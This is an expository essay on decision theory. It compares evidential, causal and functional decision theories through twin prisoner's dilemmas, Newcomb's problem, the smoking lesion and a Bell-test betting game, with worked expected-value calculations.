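| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.05 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits |

These are the careless clerk's figures when e is 0.1, because the unknown answer takes the place of the coin. The mutual information falls much faster than the rate of agreement. At an error rate of one in four, the copies still agree more than half the time, but one copy's answer provides almost no information about the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that errors weaken the link. If one calculator shows 7,336, we can be fairly sure that another doing the same sum will too, but a cosmic ray might have caused an error in either one.

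A high rate of agreement does not establish a correlation. Two copies that each err independently at a rate of 0.1 agree 82 per cent of the time. But if an observer already knows that the procedure says yes, she learns nothing more about one copy by seeing what the other does, just as a witness who saw the coin land learns nothing from Alice's slip. Two strangers who each say yes nine times out of ten, for unrelated reasons, also agree 82 per cent of the time.

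When many answers are possible, two mistakes rarely match. Suppose that calculators err independently, each one time in ten, and that an error is equally likely to produce any of 100 wrong numbers. Two calculators then agree about 81 per cent of the time, and when they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 8,101. With only two possible answers, it would be 1 in 82. Each calculator is 900 times as likely to show the right number as any particular wrong one. So if two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, and we had no prior reason to prefer either number, the odds are 900 to 1 that 56,088 is right rather than 56,086.

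All of this assumes the errors are independent. If both calculators came from a batch with the same wiring fault, they might both show 56,086. They would then agree more often than the formula predicts, but they would both be computing something other than multiplication.

Some processes magnify tiny errors. One such process doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number, and repeats. If two copies start a billionth apart, the gap doubles at each step, and after about 30 steps the two numbers no longer resemble each other. The weather behaves in a similar way, and perhaps brains do too, so two people who differed by only one molecule in the morning might be thinking about different things by evening. A digital computer keeps small disturbances from building up by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step.

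Small differences between copies matter more when a decision is close. If the reasons strongly favour one option, many slightly different trains of thought will lead to it, but if they are evenly balanced, a trivial difference can make the copies choose differently. Imperfect copies are therefore most likely to match when the choice is easy. But an outside observer could often have predicted an easy choice anyway, so watching one copy would tell them little more about what the other will do.

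The definition of subjunctive dependence is least helpful when two functions are similar but not identical. A calculator that rounds to three figures, and so shows 56,100 for our sum, doesn't compute the same function as an ordinary calculator, though the two are clearly related. Two people's ways of reaching decisions are presumably much less alike than these calculators are.

MacAskill points out that a forecaster can often predict a choice without running anything like the chooser's algorithm, for example by knowing only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other. On a natural reading, such a prediction doesn't depend subjunctively on the choice at all, but Demski suggests that it might depend on it a little. Suppose one Scot in ten read a certain fairy tale as a child, and the story affects how they choose. If one of these readers chose differently, the others might too,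 and the national tendency the forecaster relies on would shift by up to 10 per cent.

MacAskill also describes a series of processes, each slightly more like a mind that models the chooser than the one before. At some point in the series, mere correlation must turn into subjunctive dependence, even though neighbouring processes are almost indistinguishable. Demski replies that other decision theories also contain sudden switches, because a tiny change in the value of one option can make it better than another. This is true, but those switches happen when one smoothly changing quantity overtakes another. Subjunctive dependence, as defined, is all-or-nothing, because two systems either compute the same function or they don't. Correlation has degrees, so a version of subjunctive dependence that worked for real people would need degrees too, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure them.

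### Which function does a machine compute?

There may be no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. For 123 × 456, it shows −56,088. If the sign means what it means here, this calculator multiplies and then flips the sign, so it computes a different function. But if people in that country write "−" for positive numbers and nothing for negative ones, it computes the same function in a different notation. MacAskill concludes that the two calculators are just physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret it.

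One reader replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate the states of one into the states of the other without losing anything, and that this is enough for the theory. This is clearly right for correlation, because mutual information doesn't change when we relabel the outcomes. If we see −56,088 on the foreign calculator, we can work out what ours will show, whatever the minus sign means.

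However, allowing translations raises a larger problem, which MacAskill anticipates. Most accounts of physical computation let us match physical states with computational ones in many different ways, so a single object may perform a huge number of computations at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to be isomorphic to an agent's decision procedure. Supposing that the procedure had a different output would then require supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, and that finding one is a serious difficulty. But he thinks we need such an account in any case, because whether an organism is suffering, for example, seems to depend on which computations take place in it.

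For a limited reasoner, the difficulty of the translation gives a partial answer. We can match the cracks in a rock with the steps of any calculation, but to write the code book for 123 × 456 we would first have to do the multiplication. We would therefore learn nothing from the rock that we hadn't put into the code ourselves. The code for the foreign calculator is a single rule about minus signs, which we can write down before we know any answers. *Logical Induction* cites a related argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that questions about logical uncertainty can't be settled without considering how hard things are to compute.

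This separates rocks from calculators, but "easy to translate" is a matter of degree and depends on who is translating. It may be enough to explain why one system is useful evidence about another, but it doesn't determine which parts of the world to treat as different when we imagine a procedure giving a different output, which was MacAskill's main concern.

### Duplicates with no shared history

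Some duplicates might have no common origin, unlike two calculators from one factory or an agent and a copy that somebody made of her. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has argued that if space is infinite and matter is distributed randomly enough, each of us has exact duplicates somewhere. A region of a given size can contain only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements of particles, and in an endless series of random arrangements every possible one recurs. Nobody knows whether space is infinite. If it is, Alice may have a duplicate so far away that their past light cones do not overlap, which means no event could have influenced both of them.

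The copies' likeness doesn't need a common cause, because we picked them for being alike. Suppose that people on Mars and Venus toss fair coins at the same moments for a year. The results are independent. But if we keep only the matching pairs, we can infer each remaining result on Venus with certainty from the one on Mars. Whether a pair matches is a common effect of the two tosses, and selecting by a common effect can create a correlation between independent causes. We select in the same way when we search an infinite universe for someone exactly like Alice.

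Selection doesn't explain everything the duplicates do. Suppose we pick out a person who is exactly like Alice at noon, in surroundings exactly like hers. A minute later, Alice chooses tea. We did not select the duplicate for choosing tea, but if the same deterministic laws of nature hold in both places, the duplicate chooses it too. Their agreement follows from their likeness at noon and the shared laws. A law of nature isn't a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, because it is not an earlier event and no one can intervene on it. If the laws do involve chance, and someone in Alice's exact state at noon chooses tea with probability 0.9 and coffee otherwise, the duplicates agree 82 per cent of the time, as imperfect copies do when e is 0.1.

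How we define a duplicate therefore matters. If Alice means "someone who is like me in every way, including what I choose next", then her duplicate agrees with her by definition, because anyone who chose differently would not count. If she means "someone who was like me up to noon", then saying they will agree is a prediction, which depends on the laws of nature and could be wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a less extreme case, in which explorers find a calculator on the far side of the universe that works out the same sums as ours. They suggest that humans and aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently, and that logical or mathematical structures might explain the match without causing it. Each calculator has its own ordinary causal history, in which its makers tested it until it gave correct answers. Those histories need not share any events, because each sum has only one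 correct answer.

The explorers could check for a common origin the way Sober does with matching essays. If the alien calculator also shows 56,088 for 123 × 456, that is no evidence that it shares a maker with ours, since any working calculator would show the same. But if both showed the same wrong answer, such as 56,086, the explorers would have good reason to look for a common maker.

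## When a correlation is a reason to choose

Suppose somebody makes an exact copy of Alice, takes the copy to another planet, and asks the two to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. They can't communicate, and each cares only about her own score. Alice will score more by defecting, whatever her copy does. But the two reason alike, so if Alice defects, her copy will almost certainly defect too, and both will do worse than if they had both cooperated. Decision theorists disagree about whether this correlation gives Alice a reason to cooperate.

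### How to calculate what an act is worth

On both of the main theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the problem with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam:

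| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Studies** | 1 | −8 |
| **Doesn't study** | 5 | −2 |

The student notices that not studying is better whether she passes or fails, so she decides not to study. She has overlooked that studying makes her more likely to pass. If she would pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

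The probabilities therefore have to depend on the act. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state of the world, s, given that the agent performs the act, a:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a,s)

Here u(a,s) is the value of the outcome when the agent does a in state s. In effect, V(a) measures how good it would be to learn that one had done a. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that each state would have if an intervention set the act:

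U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a,s)

The formulas give the same result for the student, because studying is correlated with passing only because it helps cause passing. They can give different results when an act is correlated with a state it does not influence. P(s | do(a)) then equals P(s), the probability the agent gives the state before taking her own act into account. Supporters of each theory accuse the other side of repeating the student's mistake of using probabilities that do not depend on the act in the right way.

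### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Alice's scores against her copy are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that, whichever option Alice chooses, she expects her copy to match it with probability p. On evidential decision theory:

V(cooperate) = 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

V(defect) = 5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

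Cooperating is worth more when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, or when p is greater than 5/7 (about 71 per cent). With a perfect copy, p is 1, so Alice expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. An imperfect copy can also be enough. If Alice has no idea beforehand which choice their common procedure will produce, and each of them independently misapplies it less than about 17 per cent of the time, their choices will match more than 5/7 of the time.

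Two strangers who both usually cooperate will often match by chance, so a high rate of matching alone does not give either of them a reason to cooperate. If a stranger cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever Alice does, her expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so if she is an evidential decision theorist, she defects. She cooperates only if the other player is sufficiently more likely to cooperate given that she cooperates than given that she defects.

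On causal decision theory, Alice gives her copy some probability q of cooperating. Her own choice does not influence the copy, so she must use the same q for both options:

U(cooperate) = 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

U(defect) = 5 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4q + 1

Defecting is better for Alice by q + 1 points, which is at least one point whether she is certain her copy will cooperate or certain it will defect. Alice and her copy get 1 point each if they both follow causal decision theory and 3 points each if they both follow evidential decision theory.

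### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You have a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who is usually right put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She can no longer change what is inside.

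If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, the evidential value of taking one box is $950,000 and the evidential value of taking both is $51,000. Evidential decision theory favours one box whenever she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Causal decision theory always favours both, because your choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets you an extra $1,000 whatever that box contains.

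Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) illustrates this with a story about two embezzlers, each of whom has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last minute, each can replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Whether an embezzler receives the million depends on her partner's choice, as it does on the predictor's in Newcomb's problem, and she can secure an extra thousand either way.

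People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and those who take both usually leave with $1,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so clever. The two-boxers' answer in the textbook is that people who fly business class are also richer than those who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky to find a full box and then gave up $1,000 for nothing.

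Two-boxers also ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will want you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. You know what her advice would be, so it seems you should follow it even if she doesn't exist. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose reply to a similar argument Neal quotes, objects that learning what is in the box changes the problem. Your choice is a sign of what the box contains only until you know the contents, so the right choice may be different once you know.

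This reply has an odd consequence. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you what is in the box. Once you have seen it, you will take both boxes, which is a sign that she left it empty. According to the textbook, an evidential decision theorist should give up a tenth of the million to avoid seeing inside, even though that will not put any money in the box. Philosophers have argued over cases like these for more than fifty years without agreeing.

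### When the agent's own knowledge removes the correlation

Evidential decision theory does not recommend acting on every correlation. Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma, and both see the same coin toss before each round. Both have always cooperated on heads and defected on tails, so their choices have always matched. The evidential formula uses everything Alice knows, including the result of the toss. On heads, she expects Bob to cooperate whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5. On tails, she expects him to defect whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1. The coin screens off Bob's choice from hers, like the clerk's card in the game of chicken, and both theories recommend defecting.

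Medical examples are harder because the agent often can't see the common cause. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. According to the textbook, evidential decision theory apparently implies that such people should stop.

Suppose the companies were right, and that 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers carry the gene. Carrying it costs 100 points because of the disease, and smoking adds 1 point of pleasure. Then:

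V(smoke) = 1 − 0.20 × 100 = −19

V(abstain) = 0 − 0.02 × 100 = −2

An evidential decision theorist who uses these figures will abstain, but abstaining can't remove a gene. If g is the probability that the agent carries the gene, the causal values are 1 − 100g for smoking and −100g for abstaining, so smoking is better by 1 point whatever g is. Nearly everyone who discusses the case agrees that the agent should smoke, so the case has become the standard objection to evidential decision theory.

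The usual reply is the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in detail. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them crave cigarettes, then an agent can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Suppose that a quarter of people with the craving carry the gene, and nobody without it does. If 80 per cent of smokers and 8 per cent of non-smokers have the craving, we get the same 20 and 2 per cent as before. But an agent who knows about her own craving should use different figures:

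| | Probability of the gene | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the craving** | 25% | −24 | −25 |
| **Doesn't have it** | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Her craving is already evidence that she has the harmful genes. Smoking adds no further evidence, so evidential decision theory, too, now recommends smoking.

The defence works only if the agent can notice what the gene does to her. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that gives her migraines and tends to make her eat bananas, but she feels no craving. If she has no other clue to her potassium level, the evidential formula may still favour skipping a banana that would do her no harm. Eells would reply that a common cause can affect a rational person's choices only by changing what she believes or wants, and that she can know her own beliefs and desires.

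Neal answers that a cause might also affect how a person reasons. He imagines a society in which everyone enjoys smoking and knows that it doesn't cause cancer. The lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule that recommends smoking. Carriers and non-carriers have the same desires and beliefs, so there is no tickle to notice. A person learns that she probably has the lesion only when she concludes that she should smoke. Neal thinks that she should smoke anyway, because she knows that her conclusion didn't cause the lesion. He acknowledges that this judgement is intuitive and that an evidential decision theorist might not share it.

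Copies are more like the people in Neal's story than like smokers with a craving. Alice knows her own beliefs and desires and knows that her copy has the same ones, but this doesn't tell her what either of them will do. If she notices partway through her reasoning that she is inclined to cooperate, she can infer that her copy is too. She may then be tempted to treat her copy's cooperation as settled and defect to get 5 points. But her copy has noticed the same inclination and feels the same temptation.

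Alice's inclination would screen off her copy's choice only if the steps between inclination and choice happened independently in each of them. That may be roughly true of imperfect copies who make random mistakes. With exact copies in identical surroundings, every later step of Alice's reasoning also takes place in her copy. Only the final result of the reasoning would screen off the copy's choice, and by the time Alice knows that result, she has already decided. The tickle defence therefore gives an evidential decision theorist a reason to smoke but no reason to defect against an exact copy.

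### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses exact copies to argue that causal decision theory is wrong. In his example, you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you, move the copy light-years away, and give you both exactly the same inputs, including identical simulated rooms with whiteboards. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

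Carlsmith suggests trying out the whiteboard before you choose. If you want certain words to appear on your copy's board, you need only write them on yours. The boards will match even if you change your mind at the last moment, act on a whim, or are offered ten million dollars to make them differ. In the same way, either you will both send the million or you will both take the thousand. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the thousand, and concludes that in some sense you can "control" events that you do not causally affect. He regards this as a very strange fact about the world.

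This sort of control doesn't let you causally influence your copy or send it a signal. If an engineer reached into your room and changed the words on your whiteboard, your copy's board would stay the same. If you learned something your copy didn't know and tried to write it down, you and your copy would no longer have identical inputs, so the boards might not match.

Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Carlsmith has confused good news with control. Learning that you are about to send the million would be good news, because it would show that your copy is about to send you a million too. But on their view, the purpose of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news about them. Your act doesn't affect your copy's choice, and whatever your copy chooses, you will have a thousand dollars more if you take the thousand.

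Carlsmith answers the charge that one-boxers and cooperators merely manage the news. Someone who fears that her candidate has lost an election might refuse to read the newspaper, or write a happier headline on the front page. If she is rational, neither act changes how likely she thinks it is that the candidate lost, so evidential decision theory doesn't recommend them. Writing on your own whiteboard, however, does change what you should expect to be on the other one.

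The two sides disagree about how to treat a choice. The causal formula treats Alice's choice as if something outside her had set it, which would break its link with her copy's choice. But if Alice chooses by ordinary reasoning, the correlation stays intact, as it did when the experimenter set the barometer's dial to match the pressure. Carlsmith's argument relies on the fact that no choice open to an agent like Alice would break the link. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that we should evaluate an act by what it would bring about, even if the agent can't perform it in the way the formula describes.

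Causal decision theory and its opponents both need some way to consider options that the agent will turn out not to choose, because she doesn't know which those are while she is deliberating. A critic might object that if the program is deterministic and will in fact defect, it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if it had cooperated, since it can't give a different output for the same input. But this objection counts equally against saying that the copy would still have defected, so it doesn't help causal decision theory.

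Carlsmith also considers how far this reasoning might extend. Suppose you read about prison camps in the First World War and hope that the guards were kind. If your own kindness is slight evidence about theirs, perhaps you have a slight reason to be kind. An evidential decision theorist can reply that your knowledge of your character and of the historical record may screen off almost all of this correlation. But if any remains, she has to accept that it gives you a reason to be kind.

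### Functional decision theory

Many people think that Alice should cooperate with her copy and that smokers with the gene should keep smoking. Causal decision theory recommends smoking but not cooperating. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, but needs the tickle defence to recommend smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to recommend both.

On this theory, the agent should think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. For each possible output, she imagines the function returning it everywhere the function is computed. Alice therefore cooperates, because she gets 3 if her function returns "cooperate" and her copy cooperates too, but only 1 if it returns "defect" and they both defect.

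A good predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of the agent, which works as a kind of twin, so the agent imagines a full box if she takes one and an empty box if she takes both. But a gene does not compute anything about what the agent will decide. When she imagines smoking and then imagines abstaining, she keeps the probability that she has the gene the same, and smoking is better. The three theories compare as follows:

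| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stranger who follows a coin that both players see** | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Exact copy** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Newcomb's problem** | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| **Smoking gene that causes no noticeable craving** | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |

To show that the difference between predictors and genes is more than a matter of taste, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. She would not commit to giving up smoking, because that would not affect the lesion. The two cases therefore differ even by causal standards. A causal decision theorist will reply that this is a reason to make the commitment while it can still affect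 what is in the box, but not a reason to take one box after the contents are fixed.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory gives absurd advice to people who already know their situation. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory can recommend refusing, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people don't target those who would refuse. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He raises a similar objection about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. You can see a million dollars in one and a thousand in the other, but the theory recommends leaving the thousand behind.

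The blackmail case depends on an extraordinarily accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and blackmailers always target the people who would pay, then refusers lose less on average than payers only if blackmailers wrongly target fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, and he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares count resistance to extortion among their theory's advantages.

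Functional decision theorists also claim that people who follow their theory do better overall. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count the blackmail they avoid. Even then, someone might punish people for following functional decision theory, and in that world it would be better to follow another theory.

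Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is fair if it rewards or punishes people only for what they decide or would decide, not for how they reach their decisions. Newcomb's predictor doesn't care why you take one box, so in their view she punishes people for taking both boxes, not for being rational.

This answer doesn't deal with another of Schwarz's examples. In it, you are deciding whether to have children and know that they would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz argues that the theory therefore recommends having children and being miserable. The outcome depends partly on your father's behaviour, so the case may fall outside the range in which Yudkowsky and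 Soares claim their theory does best. But they still need to explain why this recommendation is good, or why the theory does not make it.

Schwarz also asks why the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. She could suppose instead that she is the kind of person who cooperates, which is an ordinary claim that might have been true. But we would then have to decide what else would be different if she were. If her genes would be different too, the theory might imply that she shouldn't smoke.

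Schwarz prefers to change what agents care about. Suppose that Alice values her copy's points as much as her own. If her copy cooperates, the total is 3 + 3 = 6 points if Alice cooperates and 5 + 0 = 5 if she defects. If her copy defects, the totals are 5 and 2. Cooperation is now better in both cases, so a causal decision theorist will cooperate. He suggests that evolution may have produced cooperative people by making them care about others, not by giving them a different theory of rational choice. This is a plausible explanation of why people cooperate, but it doesn't settle whether a selfish copy should cooperate.

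### Which rule would be better to have?

Like Schwarz, Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that philosophers often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes that the best theory is the one that would produce the highest average utility if a policy-maker made everyone in a population follow it, perhaps through education.

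In the smoking case, causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory by this measure if people have accurate beliefs and their decision theory affects their welfare only through what they do. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition. A predictor who observes a person's eye movements or brain activity may detect signs of how she reasons. Her decision theory is then an ordinary common cause of the prediction and her choice.

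Let x be the small sum in the transparent box and z the large sum that may be in the opaque one. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if everyone followed causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists always collect x, but their theory reduces their chance of getting z by Δ. Their average advantage is therefore:

x − Δ × z

This is positive only if Δ is less than x/z. If x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so evidential decision theory does better if the choice of theory changes the prediction in more than one case in a thousand.

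Δ differs from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor might be right about most people because she knows their age and education, but be unable to detect a change in how they reason. If somebody then taught them all a different theory, her predictions would stay the same, and many of them would be wrong. Δ would be zero, and causal decision theory would give better results.

The same distinction applies to copies. If Alice chooses her decision rule before she is copied, the copy will have the same rule, so a rule of cooperating with copies will earn her 3 points instead of 1. If only her rule changes after the copying, cooperating will earn her 0 points instead of 1 against a copy that defects, or 3 instead of 5 against one that cooperates. Causal decision theory recommends the cooperative rule in the first case because Alice's choice of rule affects both players.

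Sjölander's measure ranks rules, not individual acts, so it doesn't settle what a person should do when facing the boxes. A two-boxer can agree that schools should teach people to take one box and still think it is better to take both when actually choosing.

### Predictors that could exist

Neal argues that philosophers have failed to agree about Newcomb's problem because they haven't considered how the predictor works. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. She could achieve this without advanced technology by grouping people according to traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, then finding out how often people in each group take one box.

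In one of his examples, 80 per cent of participants belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. The predictor predicts that everyone in the second group and a randomly chosen 14 per cent of the first will take one box. Her predictions are then correct for 77 per cent of one-boxers and 77 per cent of two-boxers. To collect realistic data, she would first have to deceive many people into thinking that she could already predict their choices, which would be difficult and unethical, but possible.

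This is a genuine Newcomb problem only if a participant's choice is still evidence about the prediction after she accounts for everything else she knows. Knowing her group and how the predictor treats it screens off the prediction from her choice, as the craving did with the gene. The predictor can avoid this by keeping the groups secret or basing them on something obscure, such as brain volume. A participant might also think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes and doubt that the predictor could have anticipated it from statistics about other people. An unusual argument gives Alice no such reason to doubt that her copy will choose as she does, because the same argument occurs to her copy.

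Neal thinks people should take both boxes when the predictor uses groups. To persuade one-boxers, he describes a simpler case in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose you live in Toronto and know that 80 per cent of the city's adults would make the same choice, but not whether they would take one box or both. The predictor fills the opaque box for every participant if most adults would take one box, and leaves it empty for everyone if most would take both. If you think of yourself as typical, your choice will match the majority's with probability 0.8. The evidential value of taking one box is therefore $800,000, and that of taking both is $201,000.

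But everyone in the city has the same amount in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers can no longer ask why two-boxers aren't rich. The example is powerful because your choice is just as good a sign of the million as it would be with a personal prediction, yet it is hard to believe that leaving $1,000 behind would help you. A committed evidential decision theorist could still reply that one-boxers do better on average across different cities, most of which she can't observe. Neal would say that she has no more control over which kind of city she lives in than over whether she has the gene.

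He makes one exception. He thinks that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, as many philosophers believe, then a person facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. She should give each possibility a probability of 1/2, so the causal advantage of taking one box is:

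1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Here causal decision theory also recommends taking one box, for an ordinary causal reason. The calculation assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to have the money, even though she will probably cease to exist soon after she decides. Neal thinks she would want this, since she has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and doesn't know that she is the simulation.

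The exception does not directly apply to Alice and her copy. Even if Alice can't tell whether she is the original, cooperating raises only the other player's score, which we have assumed she doesn't care about. Neal defends defection in the prisoner's dilemma on this assumption. But if a simulated person can't help caring about the person whose thoughts she shares, it is hard to see how an exact copy could be indifferent to her original. If the two care about each other's scores as much as their own, a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate that does not depend on the correlation.

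## Betting on entangled particles as a test of causal decision theory

Nobody has built a nearly perfect Newcomb predictor or made an exact copy of a person, so arguments about whether to act on acausal correlations usually depend on imaginary cases. But physicists routinely produce entangled particles. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, uses them to construct a bet that pays off for almost everyone who accepts it, but he argues that causal decision theorists should refuse it. If he is right, following their theory would lead to bad decisions in a situation that an ordinary optics laboratory could set up.

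### Two formulas with the same form

Cavalcanti uses a version of causal decision theory developed by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent considers every detailed hypothesis, K, about how the things she cares about depend causally on her act. She works out how probable each outcome would be under each K, then averages these probabilities, weighting each K by the probability she gave it before taking her act into account. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses differ in whether the million dollars is in the opaque box.

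Suppose that Alice presses a button x and sees a result a, while somebody far away presses a button y and sees a result b. If neither person can influence what happens at the other end, the causal probabilities are:

P(a,b | x,y) = Σ P(K) × P(a | x,K) × P(b | y,K)

A local hidden variable theory explains the same results by some state of affairs λ in their shared past:

P(a,b | x,y) = Σ P(λ) × P(a | x,λ) × P(b | y,λ)

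The formulas have the same form because they rest on the same two assumptions: the weights P(K) and P(λ) don't vary with the buttons pressed, and K and λ screen off what happens at one end from what happens at the other.

A physicist who proposes a local hidden variable theory thinks these assumptions are true, but Bell tests show that they can't both be true. A causal decision theorist uses fixed weights for a different reason. Even if she believes that her act is correlated with K, she leaves the correlation out because her act doesn't influence K. Her causal probabilities therefore can't make the CHSH sum greater than 2 on average, whatever she expects to observe.

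### The marble boxes game

In Cavalcanti's game, Alice is in Amsterdam with a long row of sealed boxes. Each has a red button and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble of the same colour marked +1 or −1. Each box works only once. Bob, a game-show host, has a matching row in Brisbane, where Alice's friend Charlie presses buttons at random at the same moments as Alice. For each pair of boxes, Bob multiplies the numbers on the two marbles. He averages the products for each combination of colours and uses the averages to calculate the CHSH sum, which Cavalcanti calls F, with red as question 0 and green as question 1. Alice can either take $1,000 and go home or play the game, which pays $1,000,000 if F is greater than 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She has often watched the show, and nearly everyone who plays wins.

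Bob says that each box already contains a red marble and a green marble with numbers printed on them. If these numbers did not depend on which buttons were pressed, they would be an ordinary plan made in advance, and F could not average more than 2. Bob says the machine that made the boxes somehow had information about which buttons Alice and Charlie would press, and printed the numbers accordingly.

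Alice can't check this, because opening a box destroys the marbles, and pressing one button destroys the marble of the other colour. If she could read a prediction, she could press the other button and make it false.

As a causal decision theorist, Alice reasons that the numbers are already on the marbles and that she can't change them. The probability she gives each possible set of numbers doesn't depend on which buttons she considers pressing, so she calculates that F will be about 2 at most and that, with enough boxes, she has almost no chance of passing 2.8. She therefore takes the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist plays and expects to win nearly $1 million.

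Entangled particles can replace the marbles. Quantum mechanics predicts that F will be about 2.83, and with a million ideal pairs it would typically vary by only about 0.003. Vijayadharan and colleagues measured 2.583 with real, imperfect equipment, so a host who used their apparatus would have to lower the threshold to about 2.4, which is still well above 2.

Cavalcanti also describes a variation on Newcomb's problem to make Alice's refusal look more familiar. There are a million closed boxes and an open one containing $1,000. Alice must pick one closed box and may take the open one too. If the predictor expects her to leave the open box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box that Alice will pick. Otherwise, the predictor puts it in a random closed box. For a causal decision theorist, any closed box has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the money, and so an expected value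 of $1, so she takes the $1,000 as well.

The tickle defence can't reconcile the two theories here, because it works only if the agent can notice the common cause, as a smoker notices her craving. If quantum results depend on hidden variables, nobody can learn their values before choosing. Cavalcanti points out that anyone who knew them could use them to send messages faster than light.

### How the advice depends on the physics

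What a causal decision theorist should do depends on how she explains the quantum correlations. Cavalcanti considers four causal readings:

| Reading | Highest expected F, using causal probabilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **No cause** | 2 | Take the $1,000 |
| **Influence faster than light** | 2.83 | Play |
| **Superdeterminism** | 2 | Take the $1,000 |
| **Backward causation** | 2.83 | Play |

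If pressing a button influences the distant result, or influences the particles at their source in the past, Alice's choices help cause the winning pattern, so her causal probabilities agree with quantum mechanics. Superdeterminism is like Bob's story about the machine, so believing it would lead her to refuse the bet.

Cavalcanti is less certain about the interpretation on which the correlations have no cause. He argues that people who accept it presumably think an act influences only events in its future light cone. If so, Alice can't influence the distant result and has to use the formula that limits F to 2. Most of the later debate is about this step.

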